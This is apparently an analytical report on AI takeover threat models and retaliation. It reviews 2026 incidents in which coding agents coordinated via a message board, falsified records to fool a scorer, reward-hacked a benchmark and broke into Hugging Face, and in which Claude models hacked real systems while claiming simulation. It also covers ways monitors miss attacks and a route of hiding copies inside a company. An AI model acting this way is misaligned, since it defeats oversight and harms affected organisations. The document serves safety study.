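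An overconfident AI can weigh the consequences of an attack correctly and still attack when it shouldn't. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found the largest error in Gemini agents that had just finished their tasks. They put their chance of having succeeded at 77%, but their actual success rate was 22%. The AI in Carlsmith's example from the previous section gains 80 from a successful takeover, loses 50 from a failed one, and gets 30 from its current job. If it believes its chance of success is 77%, it expects an attack to be worth about 50, which is more than its job is worth, so it attacks. If its real chance is 22%, the attack is worth about −21.

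Some evidence suggests that weaker models are worse at judging their own chances of success, as titotal's second simulation assumes. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small models with leading ones on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38. On harder tasks, the models lowered their expectations, but by less than their performance fell, so the errors grew to 15 and 41 points. However, Barkan and colleagues found that newer or larger models were not generally better at this, except in the Claude family.

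Nobody knows how well these results carry over from programming to taking over the world. An AI might be more careful with so much at stake. But it would also have much less experience to learn from, since it couldn't practise a takeover without risking exposure, and the models that improved in the job experiment did so by failing first.

### When the AIs share the same mistake

The first simulation treats the AIs' errors as independent, which would be a strange assumption for 1,000 copies of one model, because they have the same training and would probably go wrong in the same way. Some AI safety researchers expect most advanced AIs to be very similar, because training a new model costs far more than running extra copies of an existing one, and competitors tend to imitate whatever worked. They argue that similar misaligned AIs could also coordinate easily, so the AIs would all attack together,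 without warning, when the time was right.

It is easy to work out how much shared errors matter, though the following calculation is not titotal's. Split each AI's error into a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own. If the correlation between any two AIs' errors is ρ, the shared part has a standard deviation of 2√ρ years and the individual part 2√(1 − ρ). Only the individual part separates the earliest AI from the rest. Among 1,000 AIs, the earliest therefore attacks before the group's shared estimate by an average of

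3.24 × 2 × √(1 − ρ) years

With a correlation of 0.9, that is only about 2 years, compared with 6.5 if the errors are independent.

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models hundreds of questions that can only be answered with a rough estimate. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The models were fairly small, and the questions were unrelated to takeovers.

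Measurements for other models vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the models' correlation is shared bad luck, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found only about 0.25 for pairs of models judging whether statements were true. The table applies these figures to 1,000 AIs.

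| Correlation between errors | First attack, on average | Chance that the first attack is not premature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 3.5 | practically zero |
| 0.25 | year 4.4 | practically zero |
| 0.59 | year 5.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.77 | year 6.9 | 4% |
| 0.9 | year 7.9 | 14% |

A premature first attack remains likely even when the correlation between AIs' errors is 0.9, but it is much less premature than at lower correlations. An AI that strikes 2 years early is far more dangerous than one that strikes 6 years early. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so errors could become more correlated as AIs improve, which may favour the AIs.

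If the copies can communicate, they might agree on a date and stop any of them from attacking early. But this wouldn't correct an error they all share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model debate their answers for three rounds, the spread between answers shrank by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

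Coordination makes the outcome much more of a gamble for both sides. With a correlation of 0.9, a group that attacked together at its shared estimate would still be early half the time, and more than two years early about one time in seven. A failed joint attack would expose every copy at once. But the other half of the time, the group would be fully prepared, and people would have had no smaller attack to warn them.

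Copies of the same AI model may not find it easy to coordinate. Companies adapt them to different jobs, so they may end up with different goals as well as different information. They would also have to discuss their plans without anyone noticing. Humans are very similar to one another too, and they can still fail to cooperate.

### A cost that other AIs share

An early attack can hurt AIs that had nothing to do with it, because people may respond by restricting all AI development. In the opening example of "When a small attack is worth its cost", an AI with prospects worth 100 expected to lose 15 from retaliation, so it refused any attack worth less than 15. If there are ten such AIs and the response hits them all equally, each of the other nine also expects to lose 15. An attacker that doesn't share their goals ignores those losses, so its threshold stays at 15. If the ten were copies with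 a common goal, each would count the full loss of 150 and should refuse any attack worth less than that.

Even AIs that cared about one another would attack too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members can each launch a project that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the group, but each judges the project's value separately. The project goes ahead more often than it should, because one member who overrates it is enough to launch it. Misaligned AIs with conflicting goals have the same problem, and they also don't care about the group.

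The danger from reckless AIs also makes it less worthwhile for the others to wait. For the growing AI in the earlier example, which starts with a 5% chance of success, each year of waiting multiplies the value of its plan by 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 (for its growing strength, its chance of staying hidden and its impatience), until its chance of success reaches 80%. Now add a yearly chance h that some other AI attacks and brings a crackdown that ends its prospects. Waiting pays only if

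1.44 × (1 − h) > 1

which requires h to be below about 31%. Thirty-seven rivals, each with a 1% chance of causing such a crackdown in a given year, are enough to push h above that. The AI should then attack immediately with its 5% chance, although it would have waited four years if it had been alone. A patient AI can therefore become an early attacker without misjudging anything, simply because it has reckless neighbours.

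### Would patient AIs restrain reckless ones?

Patient AIs have an interest in stopping reckless ones. titotal can't rule out that the patient AIs would form a cartel to destroy the reckless ones, but thinks that people might well detect the cartel and that its members would be tempted to betray one another. An AI also can't be sure that its partners are as rational as it is, and joining is risky if one in ten of them might do something foolish.

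Patient AIs also face a free-rider problem. Suppose each of ten patient AIs would lose 20 in a crackdown, and any one of them could prevent it by sabotaging the reckless AI, at an expected loss of 30 from the added risk of exposure. Sabotage would spare the group a loss of 200, but no AI would accept a loss of 30 to avoid its own loss of 20. Copies with a common goal would do better, since any of them would accept the loss of 30 to spare the group.

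A patient AI's easiest option may be to report the reckless AI to people. Doing so makes it look trustworthy and might earn it more responsibility. But people would also learn from the report that misaligned AIs exist, so the patient AI has a reason to describe the incident as an ordinary malfunction. If developers use such an AI as a monitor, it may catch clumsy attacks very reliably, but that record would be weak evidence that it would report a careful attack that served its own goals.

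### What a crackdown does to the AIs that remain

titotal expects that one attack could trigger others, as the remaining AIs realise that security is about to tighten. In a fictional scenario, people catch an AI building a secret biofactory, and as soon as the news breaks, several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs go rogue at once. People stop them all, though dozens of people die.

The AI in the growth example likewise did best by attacking at once when it was much more likely to be discovered. Each such attack would be weak, but if 24 AIs each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71%. They would also attack while people were still dealing with the first incident.

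People can reduce this danger by acting before they announce anything. An AI that learns of new inspections a month in advance has a month to attack, which it would not have if its developer paused it the same afternoon. People could also give the remaining AIs something to lose by attacking, such as a credible offer of leniency for any AI that confesses.

### Whether early failures make people safer

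On the optimistic reading, premature attacks protect people. titotal points out that the September 11 attacks led to two decades of passengers taking off their shoes at airports, and that the Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. If people defeat several weak AIs and respond with strict limits, strong ones may never exist. On this view, there should also be more warnings if misaligned AIs are common, and plenty of safe AIs to help if they are rare.

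On the pessimistic reading, early attacks remove only the careless AIs. People fix the flaws that those AIs exploited, the attacks stop, and people conclude that the problem is solved even though the careful AIs are still in place. Developers could make this worse by training new models not to repeat the failures. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical model, Alex, that understands its training and learns that it earns the most reward by deliberately appearing safe. Punishing such a model for visible attacks would teach it to avoid only the attacks that people would notice.

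titotal considers a version of this objection, in which the first attack is so feeble that people stop worrying. The answer given is that this could happen with a few rogue AIs, but that people would surely notice a series of ever stronger attacks. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests otherwise, because people get used to things that worsen gradually. Police use of drones to drop tear gas, for example, caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024 but no lasting response. A series of attacks that starts with minor malware and slowly becomes more serious might be the easiest kind to get used to. (How people have responded so far is the subject of "How strongly people retaliate against AI attacks".)

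The same post predicts that the backlash against an AI cyberattack would lead to demand for AI defences. Using AI defences could be sensible, but it would give more access and trust to whichever AIs had behaved well. If some of those AIs were misaligned but patient, the reckless attack would have helped them.

Which reading is right depends largely on what people infer from the first attack about the AIs that didn't attack. Suppose people consider two theories about 100 similarly trained AIs equally likely. In the first, each AI has a 1% chance of being misaligned, and in the second, 20%. In both, a tenth of misaligned AIs are careless enough to attack early. The chance of seeing at least one early attack is about 10% under the first theory and 87% under the second, so an early attack should make people about 90% confident in the second.

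If people find and remove every careless AI, the attacks stop, but the chance that any given remaining AI is misaligned should have risen from 10.5% before the attack to about 17%. People who treated the attacker as one faulty product would miss this and might even think the risk had fallen. The attack is therefore most useful as a reason to examine the AIs that share the attacker's training, including those that have never misbehaved.

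## What AI agents did in the 2026 hacking incidents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into an outside company's computers, and investigators later read the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Those records are some of the best evidence so far on whether current AI systems consider retaliation before doing harm. The agents took great care to avoid failing a test but thought very little about what people might do to them afterwards.

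### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were running at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

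OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible (30 to 40%, according to ExploitGym's developers), and OpenAI has never seen a model solve 198 of the 898. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they all shared a service for installing software packages.

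Agents had been misusing that service since May. During a training run, one agent left a note there asking for a file it couldn't reach, and others began finding such notes and adding their own. By May 26 some agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On June 26 agents gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and restarted its tests on July 7. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

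Late on July 8, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages for other agents. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. Submitting the calculated flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read the records of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments.

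The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers return private data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on them. More than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part in total. OpenAI says they went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

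Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, before OpenAI knew about the attack, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, nine days after its agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack, along with the models derived from it. The attack was traced, and the AI responsible lost both its running copies and its successors. An AI that planned ahead and cared about either would have had a good reason not to attack.

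### What the agents wanted

In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better test result, but the accounts differ on how the agents expected Hugging Face to help. OpenAI thinks they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they could already calculate the flags. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could receive more than one label. The model labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers.

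OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved, which makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. The inequality in "When a small attack is worth its cost" would predict this, because an agent that expects to fail anyway has little to lose by cheating. The pattern may also arise because agents with impossible tasks keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

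The experiments the agents ran on themselves give better evidence that they weighed possible losses. Some of their ideas for learning about the scorer could ruin the task of whichever agent tried them, so the organisers looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left or expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent with a very large budget left eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another dropped a plan to tamper with the scoring because it thought the plan would help in fewer than 5% of cases and put the risk of failure at perhaps more than 20%. These agents could compare a gain with a possible loss, as the retaliation argument requires, but the loss they considered was a failed task, not retaliation.

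The volunteers gave up their chances so that others could pass, which also shows that some agents cared about more than their own scores. That should have made them worry more about a crackdown, because it would hurt the whole group. But the reasons Wijk and colleagues describe for and against joining don't include the possibility that OpenAI might shut down all the agents.

### What they hid, and from whom

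At least a fifth of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined were clearly interested in falsifying those records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made the record differ from what had happened. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, but apparently had not succeeded by July 13. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to falsify a record, they were trying to fool the automated scorer.

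The agents often thought about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check was blocking their next step, but they rarely thought about hiding from people. A few gave malicious files harmless-looking descriptions, and one chose a particular stolen account because it looked more established. They didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, although anyone with the full transcripts could read it.

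One agent came close to the reasoning behind the retaliation argument. It considered keeping an attack method off the board for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch", apparently because it worried that other agents would rush to use the method and somebody would then fix the flaw. But it was thinking of withholding the method from other agents, not of giving up the attack.

Some agents failed to recognise retaliation. After Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, one concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another realised that a stolen credential no longer worked and reported this to the board.

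The agents were much more likely to think about whether the attack was allowed. Many recognised that it was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One went ahead, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen credentials. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised system. Another vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

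### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them far too long for a person to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They could not question the internal model behind the other 95%. OpenAI also chose the dates they could cover, could remove confidential details from their report, and limited them to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

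Twelve searches of the transcripts covered particular kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading security checks, but none covered thoughts about shutdown, retraining or new restrictions on AI. If many agents had been planning around those dangers, the search for attempts to deceive people would probably have found signs of it. But the searches could have missed an agent that worried briefly about shutdown and carried on.

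### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found the fourth in a set that this search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

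In the worst of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. If it believed this, it had no reason to expect retaliation, because nobody real would be harmed or would respond.

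In its first account of the incidents, on July 30, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. It became more sceptical after rerunning the model from various points in the transcript with the evidence altered. When the altered evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked. It backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the idea that it was in a simulation seems to have been more an excuse for attacking than the reason it attacked. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and says the models were also reckless, meaning they kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm.

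The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, though it carried on in most of the reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. When these models held back, they seem to have done so because they lacked permission or might cause real harm, not because they feared punishment.

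Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. These cases are therefore simpler than the one at OpenAI, where agents falsified records and organised themselves. But a model can mislead people without intending to. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the assessment also leaves out a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

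Patience is hard to measure in a model that suspects it is being tested. The AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn behaves well when it thinks people are testing it, whereas Mythos 5 did harm while insisting that it was in a test. This contrast is weak, because the exercise asked the model to hack something, and a patient AI that was sure it was in a simulation would have attacked too. But a patient AI probably would not have published malware to thousands of strangers when there were strong signs that they were real.

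Anthropic had seen milder versions of this before. Its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, had reported that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing during a business test after earlier calling the practice unethical. Anthropic has since rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but it can't show what they would do if they thought the stakes were real.

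### Experiments on the risk of getting caught

Researchers can deliberately vary the risk of detection, which nobody did in the hacking incidents. Much of this work goes back to a trading firm that Scheurer and colleagues simulated in 2023. An AI managing the firm's investments received a secret tip about a merger and had to decide whether to trade on it and what to tell its manager. They found that a model under pressure could make the forbidden trade and then hide its real reason.

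Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, ran the same scenario with seven openly available models, working either alone or in teams of three. They varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and put the models in five situations, including one with a high risk of detection and one with a low risk. They ran every combination 100 times. Single agents made the trade in 35.4% of runs, and teams in 68.2%. In 62.2% of runs, teams made the trade, misreported it and kept lying when the manager asked directly. Teams kept lying most often when the firm's survival was threatened, in 87% of runs. In this experiment, then, a threat to the firm encouraged lying more than a low risk of detection did. The models were small and old by the standards of late 2026, which limits how far the results apply to the agents at OpenAI.

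*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using 1,532 pairs of workplace tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except that one added a temptation to deceive. In some pairs, the temptation was weak checking. For example, the agent might learn that the system only checks whether all the attachments are there and otherwise trusts the agent's report. Weak checking made all nine models deceive more often on tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results.

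That is some evidence that models respond to the chance of detection, but a model may instead take loose checking as a sign that nobody cares much about accuracy, as a new employee might. Researchers could test which explanation is right by stating plainly that accuracy matters and varying only the checking.

Xu and colleagues found that threats also increased deception, though for most models by less than the other temptations did. In one example, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline will count as failure and might get it replaced. The retaliation argument is about punishment for doing harm, but this threat is of punishment for failing at the job, which an agent can avoid by lying. Threatening to replace models that fail could therefore encourage the behaviour that developers want to deter.

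Xu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of cases when given one temptation, but in only 19.3% when given four at once. Its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The researchers think the combined temptations made the manipulation more obvious and triggered the model's safety training. A model that recognised the situation as a test would behave in much the same way, so the result doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 would refuse an equally tempting real opportunity.

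Punishment after the fact has had even less effect. In the simulated society of AI agents described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, called Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept offending. It had been instructed to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more of the conflict it wanted. This illustrates why losses from retaliation have to be measured by the AI's own goals. But Anchor is a single agent with unusual instructions, so its behavior is weak evidence about AI systems in general.

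Changing what a model is inclined to do has worked much better. Onyame and colleagues trained models on general examples of honesty, none involving trading. In teams that had ethical instructions and faced a threat to the firm, persistent lying fell from 80% of runs to 3%. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tried giving its agents the instructions and software set-up from its public coding product, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In early experiments, the agents became less than a hundredth as likely to break into systems outside their task. Neither change made people more likely to catch the AI.

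### Which explanation fits

The agents clearly expected some kinds of response and planned for them. They tried to get past security checks, and they spent days preparing for a scorer that they thought would read their transcripts. The simplest explanation, that they had no concern about retaliation because they never considered how anyone would respond, therefore doesn't fit all of their behavior. It does fit the agent that mistook a lockout for an overloaded server, and the many others that wrote down plainly that they were breaking the rules.

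At the other extreme, the agents' behavior fits poorly with a long-term strategy, in which they weighed the risk of shutdown against some distant goal and decided to attack. They used several previously unknown software flaws to improve their scores on a benchmark, and OpenAI reported flaws in the package service to its developer. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the agents used up valuable resources when the stakes were very low. A long-term planner would also have tried much harder to hide from people, and would be unlikely to discuss its plans on a message board that OpenAI could copy.

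The agents' notes and tools were mainly for cheating on ExploitGym, and the agents don't seem to have had any plan for after the test. Some of what they did looks more ambitious, though. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 66 were interested in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure in general. Agents that were about to finish passed their notes to others. On July 19, a different OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package service.

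The evidence best supports an explanation between these two, that the agents' concern was limited to the task. They tried to avoid consequences that could affect a test result, such as disqualification or a blocked connection, and ignored those that would come later. Their training may explain why. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings in unintended ways. A bad score is also the main penalty a model faces in training, so it may learn to avoid penalties from the scorer but not retaliation from people. The threat of a shutdown two weeks after the test can't deter an AI like that, because the shutdown wouldn't affect its score.

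This conclusion depends heavily on what the agents wrote, and models don't always write down everything that affects their decisions. Anthropic's method of rerunning a transcript could test it more directly. Researchers could restart from the point where an agent decided whether to join the attack, and add a notice that OpenAI deletes any model that breaks into an outside company. If the agents joined just as often, that would suggest the threat of retaliation doesn't deter them. If they joined less often, researchers would still have to check whether the threat deterred them or they read the notice as a clearer instruction not to attack.

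None of this evidence can reveal an AI that successfully restrains itself, because investigators study attacks and so mostly see the systems that were careless enough to attack. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching the tens of thousands of agents it had launched for those that had come across the message board. That search would miss an agent that decided early to stay away from anything suspicious. Even the agent that refused to join because the attack was malicious wrote what either a safe AI or a patient misaligned one would have written, which is the difficulty Danaher raised.

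About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single model. The incident is evidence that this model was not patient, since hundreds of its copies would not have joined so readily if it had been. It is much weaker evidence about other models that have never caused an incident. They may be safe, they may not have faced an impossible task with a way out, or they may be better at waiting.

### Whether there will be another warning

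Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, speaking for herself rather than METR, thinks the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. This time, more than a thousand agents ran research projects together, and some sacrificed their own tasks for the group. To her, the incident felt more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover.

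She expects the route to run through an AI company. After another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running on the company's own computers. They could then interfere with the monitoring, recruit newer models as the company trained them, and gain more control as staff handed over more of the work. She thinks leading systems will probably be capable of setting up the hidden copies within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she doesn't predict a takeover by then.

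She doubts that there will be another clear warning, because the July agents were hardly trying to hide from people. They put their effort into deceiving an automated scorer, but the methods they developed also altered the records that human investigators read. Agents trying to fool people could have used the same methods. She also worries that AI companies might cover up the next incident.

One reader who disagreed went through possible ways of taking over, including advanced nanotechnology and a sudden robot coup, and thought that most would not be available within six months. This misses part of her argument, since hiding copies inside a company requires none of them. Another reader questioned whether the agents had gone rogue, and suggested that they were just trying very hard to finish a task and that communicating and hiding information had helped. The transcripts largely support that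 description, but it is only partly reassuring, because an AI could also resist shutdown to finish a task.

OpenAI presents the attack as "an outlier scenario" that depended on a combination of impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents. It adds that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But these conditions may not be so rare. OpenAI says it can't make sure every training task is solvable, and Anthropic's models also caused their damage in exercises that had gone wrong. Persistent models that can work in teams are also useful, so companies want them.

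Cotra's case is weakest in assuming that agents will soon turn their attention from the scorer to people. In July they had the skill to mislead people but very little interest in doing so, and better skills alone won't change that. Training might change it if developers respond to the attack by penalising only the violations that human reviewers notice, as in the earlier example of Alex. Agents trained this way could be the first to take the risk of retaliation seriously.

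## How strongly people retaliate against AI attacks

Fear of retaliation can deter a misaligned AI only if the AI expects people to be both willing and able to hurt it. The United States was able to strike al-Qaeda after the bombing of the USS Cole but held back. Conversely, a government facing an AI that had copied itself onto computers around the world might badly want to stop it but be unable to. The hacking incidents of 2026 offer real evidence about willingness, but the evidence about ability comes mostly from exercises and desk studies.

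### What followed the hacking incidents

The harshest response to the attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI itself, which on July 25 shut down the research model mainly responsible. The company also promised stronger protections around later training and tests, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days.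 The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack, which prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The attack began inside a test, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

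On September 10, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models' risks. That week, the independent senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), lawmakers seemed to be reacting both to the attack and to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety.

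Republican leaders opposed new controls. President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. No bill seemed to have a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Republican senator John Kennedy then proposed a much narrower measure, a kill switch that companies rather than the government would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that this was probably the only workable idea in the near term. The Senate blocked it, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

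Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards agency work out how organisations can find the AI agents on their networks, check who built them, and cut off their access. One of its sponsors, the Republican Mike Lawler, did not want to slow AI down, saying that "A pause is not a safeguard" and warning that if the United States slowed down while others sped up, "We get someone else's AI" (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026)).

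On September 29, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and sought no money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". On the same day, AI executives met Trump at the White House and signed a commitment to controls and audits, which he described as "morally binding".

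Hawley held a Senate hearing on rogue AI the next day. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Much of the argument was about China, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The Republican Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. The Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked.

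Hawley also planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor, testified that criminal hacking laws may be hard to apply because prosecutors must prove intent, a standard written for humans. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage even if no one can show it was careless (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)).

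The European Union already had the AI Act, and its AI Office had been able to enforce the Act's rules on AI developers since August 2. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, though lawyers disputed whether the Act covered them (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Act exempts research, much as the kill-switch bill exempts testing, but the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

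California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the company a public nuisance and asked a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it had already strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

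By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills, and companies were still developing advanced AI.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | What it could take from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shutdown of its research model | Carried out on July 25 | Running copies and successors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Running copies, in an emergency |
| Kennedy's company-controlled switch | Blocked in the Senate | Running copies, if the company used it |
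| Stop Rogue AI Act | Not passed | Access to other organisations' networks |
| Sanders's pause | Not passed | More capable successors |
| LASST lawsuit | Filed on September 29 | Access to outside systems |
| California lawsuit | Filed on November 16 | Nothing directly |
| European investigations | Not yet opened | Nothing directly |

### Penalties on companies and losses to AI systems

An AI loses nothing when its developer pays a fine, unless it cares about the developer's money or the fine changes how the developer treats it. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the largest fine that Stanciuc mentions under the AI Act, 3% of yearly sales, would be $1.5 billion. Defying an American shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day, about 15% of the company's daily sales. A company that depended heavily on the AI might prefer to pay that rather than shut it down.

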